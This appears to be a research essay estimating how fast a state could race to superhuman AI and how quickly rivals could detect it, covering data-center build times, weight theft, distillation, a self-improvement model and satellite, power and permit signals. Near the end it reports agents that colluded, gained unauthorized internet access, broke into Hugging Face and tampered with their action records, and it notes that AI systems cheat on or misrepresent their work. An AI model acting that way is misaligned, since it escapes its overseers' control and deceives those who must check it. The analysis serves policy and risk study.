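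xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 on February 28, 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the first cluster, equal to about 278,000 H100s, at October 19, less than eight months later. It puts the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s at June 15, 2026, fifteen and a half months after clearing began. Other builders are slower. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate of around 15 months for large clusters built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. Across the American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), reaching one gigawatt of power took from 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction, though some of those dates were forecasts.

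In China's best-documented case, construction took longer and yielded less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, work on the Inner Mongolian site began in October 2023, and the first building opened 20 months later with the equivalent of 19,000 H100s. By August 2026 the site had the equivalent of 81,000. At 40% efficiency, it would need about six months for the example run, compared with 13 days for Colossus 2.

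A dash that uses existing chips skips construction, the stage that is easiest to see by satellite. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take over all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, and Epoch assumes that Anthropic was using the site by June 1, less than four weeks later. That was an ordinary commercial deal, but a government could order a company to hand over a site just as quickly, and the building would look the same afterwards.

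Renting chips also avoids construction, but on a smaller scale. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes research and podcasts, describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with training data on hard drives in their suitcases. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. If each server held the usual eight chips and each chip was as fast as an H100, the example run would have taken them more than 16 years. Renting on this scale suits a modest model or further training on an existing one.

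### Stolen weights

A state that steals a finished model can skip pre-training. A two-terabyte file takes less than five hours to copy over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. The state then needs chips and software to run the model, and perhaps further training to adapt it.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes an open project, reports that adapting a model took about 53,000 chip-hours of continued pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That is a little over two days on 1,000 chips. The total excludes tests and discarded runs, and a larger frontier model would need more chip-hours.

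No government or company has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, so nobody knows how far theft has advanced a follower. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. Stealing a model that is already on sale would therefore gain a state about four months over downloading one legally. Stealing an unreleased model could gain it much more time, especially if the model was good enough at AI research to start work on its successor. The thief might still lack the owner's training methods and experimental results, and Barnett and Scher treat protecting these secrets as a separate problem from protecting the weights.

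### Distillation

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This avoids much of the trial and error that the stronger model needed in reinforcement learning. Hindustan Times reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

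Chinese companies also train their models on the output of American ones, on a growing scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of them of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported. By September Anthropic was accusing five companies of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months. These counts are Anthropic's own, and they don't measure how much the text improved the companies' models.

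80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, and says that China's shortage of computing power alone would predict a gap of about 13 months. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap, about as much as having four times as many chips would. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. Neither figure comes from an experiment, and China's able researchers and efficient methods must explain some of the difference. If the comparison with chips is right, distillation could help a follower as much as cutting the example run from 145 days to 36.

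A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation is widespread but noted that it can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, apparently agrees. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays a Chinese report that he told his AI staff distillation could at best keep closing the gap, and would hardly let them pull ahead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*, therefore overstates what distillation can do when he compares it to stealing the weights.

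Distillation therefore speeds up a follower only until it nears the leader, and only while it can use the leader's model, which it can't do if the model is secret. Even for public models, Anthropic says that its recent countermeasures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it doubts that this will last. But if a model a few months behind the frontier is good enough to begin an intelligence recursion, a state could reach that point through distillation without overtaking the leader.

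### Better algorithms

Algorithmic advances reduce the total FLOP in the formula. At Epoch's central estimate of threefold progress a year, a developer could repeat the 145-day run a year later in 48 days on the same chips. Epoch's range is twofold to sixfold, so the run could take from 72 days down to 24. The gains also reach trailing developers through publications, rumors and the knowledge that something is possible. DeepSeek, whose R1 model startled Washington in January 2025, had far fewer chips than its American rivals. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that any frontier capability will become widely available in less than a year.

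Computing capacity is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year. After a year of this growth and threefold software progress, the owner of the largest site could reach a fixed level of capability about ten times faster, in 15 days instead of 145, if efficiency did not drop. Developers usually use such gains to train a bigger model. But the time needed to reach any given level of capability, including any that is dangerous, will keep shrinking even without a sudden discovery.

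A sudden discovery would be harder to plan for. A tenfold saving, the size that Epoch attributes to reasoning techniques, would cut the example run to 14.5 days. If the developer kept the discovery secret, rivals estimating the run's length from the developer's chip count would still expect it to take almost five months.

### Durations by route

The ranges below have different starting points, so they can't simply be ranked. "Measured" includes dates reconstructed from satellite images and press reports, "calculated" means the figure comes from a formula or forecast, and "guess" means it is a judgment with little direct evidence. A state that has to build a site must add the length of a training run to the construction time.

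| Route | What the time covers | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a large site | Start of work to large-scale operation | 4 months (measured) | 15 months (measured) | 3.6 years (partly calculated) |
| Pre-training on existing chips | Start to end of the run | 13 days (calculated) | 3 months (measured) | 8.6 months (calculated) |
| Reinforcement learning on an existing frontier model | Start to end of the run | 10 days (guess, from small models) | 2 months (guess) | 4 months (guess) |
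| Stolen weights | Theft to an adapted, working copy | 3 days (guess) | 1 month (guess) | 3 months (guess) |
| Distillation, with the follower's own training | Leader's release to a comparable model | A few weeks (measured, on some tests only) | 4 to 6 months (measured) | 13 months (guess, if distillation adds little) |
| Algorithmic advance | The 145-day run, repeated on the same chips | 14.5 days (calculated, tenfold saving) | 48 days (calculated, threefold) | 72 days (calculated, twofold) |

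## How long a self-improvement loop could take

Each route in the table gives a developer one gain. In an intelligence recursion, each gain helps produce the next, because better AI does more research, which makes AI better still. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the newer term "recursive self-improvement" to cover both AI that improves its own files and AI that builds an entirely new system.

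The loop could run through software, chip design or building chip factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, think the hardware loops might start more gradually but could still become very fast. They also expect a loop that includes chip production to spread power across many countries and industries, while a software loop would probably concentrate it in one country or company. The software loop is harder to catch because a developer can put a better model to work on research almost at once in its existing buildings, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

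### A model of the loop

Researchers summarize the strength of the software loop with a number called r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work of a given quality a developer gets from the same chips, and cumulative research input is all the research done on the software so far.

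Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that r is 1. A project that has put in 100 units of research needs another 100 to double its efficiency. The next doubling takes 200 units and the one after that 400, because the easy ideas run out. But every doubling of efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes the same amount of time even though it needs twice as much research.

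For other values of r, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency once. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and a workforce twice as large does it:

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the last. If r is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer.

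Four months is a reasonable guess for how long the first doubling takes in the model. Epoch AI estimates that software improves threefold a year, which means a doubling every 7.6 months. If research now goes 1.9 times faster, as METR found at Anthropic, the doubling time falls to four months. This guess is rough because METR measured how quickly the models improved, not how efficient the software became, and because people still do much of the research at Anthropic.

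Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times more efficient. In months, they would take:

| r | First five doublings | Last five doublings | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 39.5 | 174.5 | 214 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.2 | 16.1 | 9.0 | 25.1 |
| 1.5 | 13.3 | 4.2 | 17.5 |
| 1.9 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1.0 | 10.7 |

At r = 1.5, if a rival notices the project after five doublings, the project is halfway to its final capability but three-quarters of the way through its timeline. The rival has 4.2 months left to act, or about 127 days. Country B, in the imagined case, needed 111 days to assess, decide and respond, so it would have 16 days to spare. At r = 1.9, it would have only 68 days and would respond six weeks too late.

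Nobody knows how many doublings would make a project dangerous, but the number matters less if r is above 1. At r = 1.5, twenty doublings take 19.2 months, less than two months longer than ten doublings would take. At r = 1, twenty doublings take 80 months and ten take 40.

The length of the first doubling matters much more, because every time in the table scales with it. If it takes two months, all the times halve. At r = 1.5, ten doublings would fit into four weeks only if the first took less than a week. David Abecassis's view that a recursion could finish in days to weeks, too quickly for MAIM, depends on a first doubling about that short. Most of the times in the table fall within Hendrycks and Khoja's "months to years".

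### Estimates of the speed

The most prominent estimates of r appear in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the neural networks behind today's AI, as well as OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper takes its figures from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on AI progress to estimate r in three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

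If r stays in that range after AI takes over all the research, and nothing else gets in the way, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In the simple model, the tenfold rise takes 17.5 months at r = 1.5, in the middle of the range, 33 months at the low end and 13 months at the high end. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited and the assumptions stylized. The historical data also come from a period when people did the research and the supply of chips kept growing, and neither would be true of a dash on fixed hardware.

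Economists have reached a longer estimate with a broader model. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research, and lets advances in one field help the others. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Infinite growth is impossible, so six years is best read as the time by which the process would have hit some limit that the simulation leaves out.

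How far software could improve before it hits a limit is even less certain. In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of the paper's researchers said he had estimated this limit by asking various people how efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's and how large they guessed the gains would be. He conceded that his simulations should have allowed a much wider range, with more weight on dramatic outcomes.

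The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has repeatedly changed its dates for the loop. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI automates coding in 2027 and reaches superintelligence later that year. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that a revision in December 2025 moved automated coding to the 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, himself predicted "around 2030".

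In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) again moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group relied mainly on METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task (in human working time) an AI can complete at a given success rate. It lowered its estimate of the horizons' doubling time from 5.5 months to about four. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years of one person's work to one year.

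That second change came from an impression of one model, and the group was unhappy with the method. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The forecasters preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up a company's engineers, and their dates barely changed. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The forecasters estimate how quickly that gain doubles and continue the trend until it reaches the level they expect of an automated coder.

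METR's November report on Anthropic considerably changed the forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters infer from METR's figures that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the conclusion. The result also depends on an uncertain number, since METR's own range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times.

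Others who read the same report disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also relays a prediction from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

Most of these forecasts concern when the loop will begin, but warning time depends on how long it lasts. *AI 2027* put less than a year between automated coding and superintelligence, and the December revision put up to about four years. Subtracting one forecast date from another is a crude way to estimate the loop's length, but the same forecasters, within eight months, gave dates implying lengths that differ by a factor of four or more. The 2026 updates moved the forecast start earlier, which doesn't by itself imply a faster loop.

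### What could slow the loop

AI researchers need chips to run on and chips for their experiments. After ten doublings of efficiency, a thousand times as many of them would be sharing the same hardware. More efficient software also reduces the computing that some experiments need, which helps if a small experiment reliably predicts what will work in a large model. Developers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but other ideas may work on a small model and fail on a frontier one. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing as frontier training runs grow, but the evidence on whether they do is unclear. Developers already spend far more on exploration than on final training runs, as Denain and Wu's figures showed.

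A larger workforce also wastes more effort. The model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. If they do only 1.5 times as much, because they duplicate work or wait for one another's results, then at r = 1.5 each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last, and ten doublings take 52 months instead of 17.5. Historical estimates of r may already account for some of this waste, but they come from communities of thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues think that one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Under the model's assumption, a thousandfold increase in researchers would cut a four-month doubling to about three hours. In practice it would take longer, because some of the research has to happen in sequence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*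 (2026) cites a July 2026 Epoch AI report titled *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

Training takes time too. Ord argues that forecasters have neglected the "generation time", the time it takes to complete the loop once. He shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless this time rapidly approaches zero, which makes such growth harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. Progress could still be faster than exponential.

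His point applies to the table, where the tenth doubling takes 15 days at r = 1.5 and two days at r = 3. If every doubling required a new three-month training run, ten would take about 31 months at either value, because training time would set the length of nearly all of them. If the shortest possible doubling took one month, the totals would be 18.5 months at r = 1.5 and 15 months at r = 3. Developers can avoid some waiting by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either would help.

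This friction would help a rival more than its effect on the total time suggests, because it lengthens the end of the dash. If each doubling takes at least three months, the last five doublings at r = 1.5 take 15 months instead of 4.2, so Country B would have more than a year rather than 127 days.

Finally, some tasks may be hard to automate. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, research would go ten times faster, but it wouldn't accelerate further unless AI took over the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult, or on how much they would slow the rest.

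A recursion of a few days or weeks looks unlikely because it would have to avoid nearly all of these frictions at once, but they don't rule out one that lasts between several months and two years. A reasonable planning range is six months to three years for a dash that starts on the day AI takes over all the research. There is a small chance that the dash is much shorter and a substantial chance that progress fades before it becomes dangerous. This range is a judgment. The low end assumes that the first doubling takes about six weeks at r = 1.5, and the high end allows for either slow training runs or an r close to 1.

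### What developers measured in 2026

A government judging how close a company is to starting the loop would look first at how much of the research AI already does. Chan and colleagues collect what the companies have reported. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI said that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance. Google said it uses AI assistance in almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". OpenAI also reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers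 an Intelligence Explosion?*

All these measurements come from the companies themselves, which studied their own staff using their own definitions. Anthropic decides what counts as high-level supervision, and another company might arrive at 15% or 40% for the same work. The companies also benefit if investors and recruits believe that their research is accelerating, though appearing to be near a dangerous threshold invites regulation. METR's study at Anthropic comes closest to an outside check.

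Even an accurate estimate of the share of research that AI does is a poor guide to how much AI speeds research up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest no faster than before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people still lead, and the 1.7 that the AI Futures forecasters derive from METR's figures is consistent with that. It could also be smaller, because much of the code that AI writes may be code that nobody would otherwise have written. A jump from 1% to 26% in five months could be the start of an intelligence explosion, or it might equally mean that AI took over the easiest quarter of the work first.

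AI systems have had mixed results on tests of particular abilities. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have autonomously produced better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and in some situations predict more accurately which research ideas will work. An automated research pipeline wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people have to check it.

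Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They say tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Fist, Khan and colleagues are more cautious in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They find good evidence of rapid progress toward automated research, but think it less clear how much this will speed up improvements in AI's capabilities. They also note that much of the best information stays inside the companies, so an acceleration could come with little warning.

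To use the model properly, an outsider would need to know how a company divides its spending among human researchers, experiments and running AI researchers, and how fast its software is improving. Knowing the share of work that AI does would not be enough, so a foreign intelligence service would have to steal these figures.

### From capability to power

In the imagined project that began with a chip order, the state had a usable weapon six months after it finished training the AI. The six months is an invented figure, and we can't replace it with a measured one because nobody has had a superhuman AI to put to military use. The interval probably depends on whether the military advantage consists of software.

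A cyberweapon doesn't need a factory, so an AI that finds flaws in a rival's power grid could be useful within weeks of its training, or even before training ends. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of a field where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They also point out that cyber defense could move at the speed of AI. The advantage might not last if the rival has AI nearly as good and uses it to repair its systems. What Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance" could therefore come quickly, but only against a rival that had fallen well behind or neglected its defenses.

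Physical weapons take longer because engineers have to run experiments, find suppliers of special materials and build production lines. Chan and colleagues think these delays might keep even a generally superhuman AI from speeding up technology very much. xAI needed about four months just to fill an existing building with chips it could buy. A missile defense for a whole country would need mostly new parts and would have to work against an enemy trying to defeat it, so a year from design to service would be remarkably fast.

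A self-improvement loop might also produce an AI that is much better at AI research than at weapons engineering. AI can quickly test whether a change to a training method helps, and it can learn from millions of such tests. In biology, and presumably in much of weapons engineering, it would depend more on experiments that are slower, more expensive and harder to interpret. The AI's owner might then have a superhuman programmer for some time before it had a superhuman weapons designer.

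In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, both critics of MAIM, doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate the others at all, for three reasons. First, AI might advance without a sudden jump, so that no country gets far ahead, and they estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States. Second, a rival could steal the model. Third, nuclear states could probably harden their forces well enough to retaliate after an AI-enabled first strike.

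The argument about small gaps is weakest if the loop is fast, because the same gap in time then means a larger gap in capability. Suppose two states run the same loop at r = 1.5, with a first doubling of four months, and one starts six months after the other. When the follower starts, the leader's software is three times as efficient as the follower's. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, its software is about 70 times as efficient. The follower could close this gap by theft, but it would have to keep stealing, because in the last months a stolen copy would be out of date within weeks.

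The argument about nuclear forces is stronger. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a state can keep its nuclear command systems physically disconnected from outside networks, where an ordinary cyberattack can't reach them. He also considers an attack in which tiny drones set off small explosions to block missile launchers, and thinks it would probably leave dozens of warheads working. An attacker would have to be confident of stopping nearly all of them, and could hardly test the method on the real target beforehand. The target might also notice the preparations and act before they were complete.

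If Delaney is right, a "strategic monopoly" would come years after superintelligence or never, and a rival that feared only nuclear disarmament would have much longer to respond than the training dates suggest. But Delaney also gives about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. Chinese leaders who expected this might act during the training run, however long the first usable weapon would actually take.

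Delaney also notes that if takeoff is very fast, China may not notice in time. If it is very slow, the United States may never get a decisive lead, in which case China would have no such lead to prevent. In between, when takeoff lasts months to years, he thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond.

This delay does not help a rival that fears loss of control, because an AI that escapes its owner doesn't need missile defense, only other computers to run on. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cyber evaluation coordinated through a makeshift message board and gained unauthorized access to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Chan and colleagues add that they tried to tamper with the records of their actions. These agents were far from superintelligent. If a more capable system did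 the same during a recursion, others could lose their last chance to stop it before the tenth doubling.

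## How soon outside observation gives a signal

A state that has started a dash is unlikely to announce it, so a rival has to look for traces from outside. In the imagined case, country B needed 50 days to get its first signal. A detection lag like that has four parts:

detection lag = time until the activity leaves a trace + wait until a sensor looks + processing time + wait until an analyst looks

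Suppose country A's company kept its chatbot running normally for the first 30 days of a dash, then cut it back to free up chips. A satellite measured the data center's heat a week later. The image took two days to reach country B's intelligence service and spent 11 days in a queue before an analyst compared it with the chatbot's decline. A satellite that passed every day would have saved about six days, and a shorter queue perhaps ten. Better equipment could not have shortened the first 30 days, because there was nothing unusual to see.

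The wait for a sensor is the easiest part to calculate. If a satellite passes every T days and a fraction p of its passes are free of cloud, then on average

wait = T × (1/p − 1/2)

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose images are free, photograph most land about every five days. The average wait for a clear image is 2.5 days under clear skies, 7.5 days if half the passes are cloudy, and more than three weeks if four in five are.

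### Watching a site go up

Builders of a large data center clear land, pour foundations and put up steel frames in the open, long before any chip runs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows one project in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. Satellite images already showed activity on May 3, 165 days earlier.

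But the May image showed only two fenced yards and some storage units near a housing development. An analyst who knows that a data center later stood there can date its beginnings from that picture, though anyone who saw it at the time had little reason to examine it closely. The satellite photographed the site soon enough, and most of the delay would have been in recognizing what the image showed.

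Once observers know about a site, they can use images to correct its owner's claims. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the first phase to December 2026. A rival that relied on the press releases would have expected the computing power more than a year too early.

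Epoch AI's tracking also usually starts with a tip. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers learn of sites from company announcements, news stories and social media posts, then check satellite images. The New York Times alerted them to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. They searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

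Outside observers tell a data center from a warehouse by its outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. Builders usually add the cooling and substation after the roof and walls, so the building can be mistaken for something else during much of its construction. As of November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 78%. An intelligence service with its own satellites should do better, but how much better probably varies by place.

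Huawei's Horinger site shows how much time can pass between images and before an analysis is published. On March 5, 2026, one building still had a crane over it, and Epoch AI judged that the building was not yet running at full capacity. An image from May 12 showed cars outside and the colored smears that spinning cooling fans leave. The building could have reached full operation at any point in the 68 days between. Epoch AI dated the opening of another building to August 18 and published its analysis 80 days later. A government in a hurry would work faster, but its analysts would also have more sites to examine.

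More frequent images are mostly a matter of money. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting*, a vendor's account of its own service, describes weekly satellite images of 886 data center campuses. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, weekly images of all the campuses would cost about $46 million a year, which a large intelligence service could easily afford.

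Radar satellites also work at night and through cloud. Each of Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites repeats its track every 12 days, so two of them can cover a site about every six days. Radar could show that a structure has appeared in an empty field during a cloudy winter. Identifying the structure is harder, and the Federation of American Scientists lists radar among the methods that still need research for data centers.

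Construction in China can be fast even by the standards of this industry. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* relays an Al Jazeera investigation that found farmland and a small village at the site of the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab in July 2025. The developer delivered the first phase about 15 months later, in late October 2026. An observer who first noticed the site after six months would still have had about nine months before it opened. But nobody was hiding this construction, and CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* describes as many as 30,000 workers in the area and multistory data centers visible from the road.

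### Heat and electricity

Chips give off heat as soon as they start working, so a satellite with a thermal sensor should detect that a site has started operating on its next pass under clear skies. SatVu, a commercial imaging company, launched its HotSat-2 satellite on March 30, 2026. The satellite can pick out details as small as 3.5 meters, which the Federation of American Scientists expects to be enough to show useful signs of a working data center. The federation presents this as a subject for research, so the real lag is still a guess. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to check whether a site is running, but a foreign government can't count on getting permission to fly one.

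Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that the owner of a hidden data center could also pump its heat into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers putting the whole data center in the sea. It concludes that observers would have their best chance of detecting it before the site opened, by watching the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

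Electricity can give a much earlier signal, because a developer has to arrange the supply before using it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* says that securing power and a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States. In some regions of China, connecting a data center can take longer than building it, according to BloombergNEF research relayed by Inc. Russia. Large projects in China now also need central government approval before construction starts. An observer who could read the applications for grid connections and government approval would have months or years of notice.

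An analyst who saw the local utility's public notice could have worked out the rough size of xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis before it opened. On July 9, 2024, the utility published a satellite image on which it had marked xAI's substations, including a future one of 150 megawatts (MW). This was 76 days after work on the site began and 55 days before Epoch AI's date for its first 100,000 chips. For comparison, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates in its appendix that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW.

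Power the developer generates for itself is harder to track. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. Observers had commissioned a flight to take the photographs, which would be difficult over a hostile country. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports that the developer of the Galaxy campus wants its own wind farms to provide over 60% of the electricity for the first two phases. If that power bypassed the public grid, an observer who could measure only the grid's load would miss more than half of the site's demand.

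Public statistics are less useful here. The US government updates its list of power plants every month through Form EIA-860M, but SynMax points out that data centers have no equivalent. An intelligence service would need the utility's own readings, which it might have to steal.

### Chips, customs records and permits

Nvidia publishes its sales about a month after each quarter ends. If a buyer takes delivery on the first day of a quarter, the sale appears about four months later, in a total that doesn't name most customers. Epoch AI assumes that chips take a quarter to get from sale to use, so these chips could have been running for a month by then. Export customs data usually cover a month and are published a month or so after it ends, so a shipment appears within about two months. A government can see its own customs records much sooner.

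Sales data can still show how many chips are missing from the public record. Epoch AI published a database on January 8, 2026, that draws on financial reports and analysts' estimates (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). In July, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used Epoch AI's figures in *How to Catch a GPU* to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their corporate owners. They think analysts could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million with no known owner. Even when a chip's owner is known, the records may not show which building it is in.

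Customs records miss chips that never cross a border. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Horinger holds an estimated 113,000 of Huawei's own chips. Epoch AI reached that figure by measuring the cooling equipment, converting it into electrical power, and working out which chips Huawei could have installed by then. The estimate from the cooling was 286 MW, compared with 304 MW from the substation and 230 MW from the backup generators. An estimate this rough would be enough to show that a site could support a large run.

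Permits often come earlier than any of this. American developers normally need an air-quality permit for backup diesel generators, and the application may include the address, the owner, blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Chinese authorities publish some filings too. Another Horinger building passed a completion filing around September 23, 2026, according to a local government announcement. Epoch AI allowed three months for installing servers and predicted that the building would start operating around December 22, which would give a reader of the announcement 90 days' notice.

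However, plans can change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, and SynMax complains that some permits are for projects that never start construction. Developers can also choose where to apply for permits. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that xAI put the first turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. An analyst who searched only Tennessee's permits would have missed them, and a secret government project might not file any permits at all.

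### People, papers and finished models

A company preparing a large project may advertise for engineers months before it starts. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post named after anti-money-laundering (AML) checks, proposes scanning job boards alongside power, water and satellite data for signs of hidden development. The post describes the idea as raw. Scanning job boards would work better for detecting a new company than a state that reassigns an existing company's staff.

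Researchers can also reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had disappeared from foreign journals and correctly inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin that April urging work on a Soviet one, but well over a year had passed since the Americans began withholding papers. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a similar change would be harder to notice now.

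Released models are the best public evidence of what a developer can do, but they come late. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. The training run lasted roughly three months, so an outsider relying on the release would have had a detection lag of about ten months from the start of the run.

Even a released model may go unnoticed at first. DeepSeek's R1, which startled Washington in January 2025, had been online as a preview since November 2024. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites The Cipher Brief's inference that American intelligence agencies had not warned officials about what DeepSeek had achieved. The preview had been public for two months, so the delay must have come from the people who should have been watching for it. A government making a dash has no reason to release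 its model.

Human sources and cyber espionage have no typical lag. A spy already working on the project, or malware already on its network, could reveal a change of plan the same day. Without such access, an intelligence service might take years to recruit someone, or never succeed. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. A service can also lose access just when it needs it, since a company that begins a secret project may move it to a separate network and tell only a few staff.

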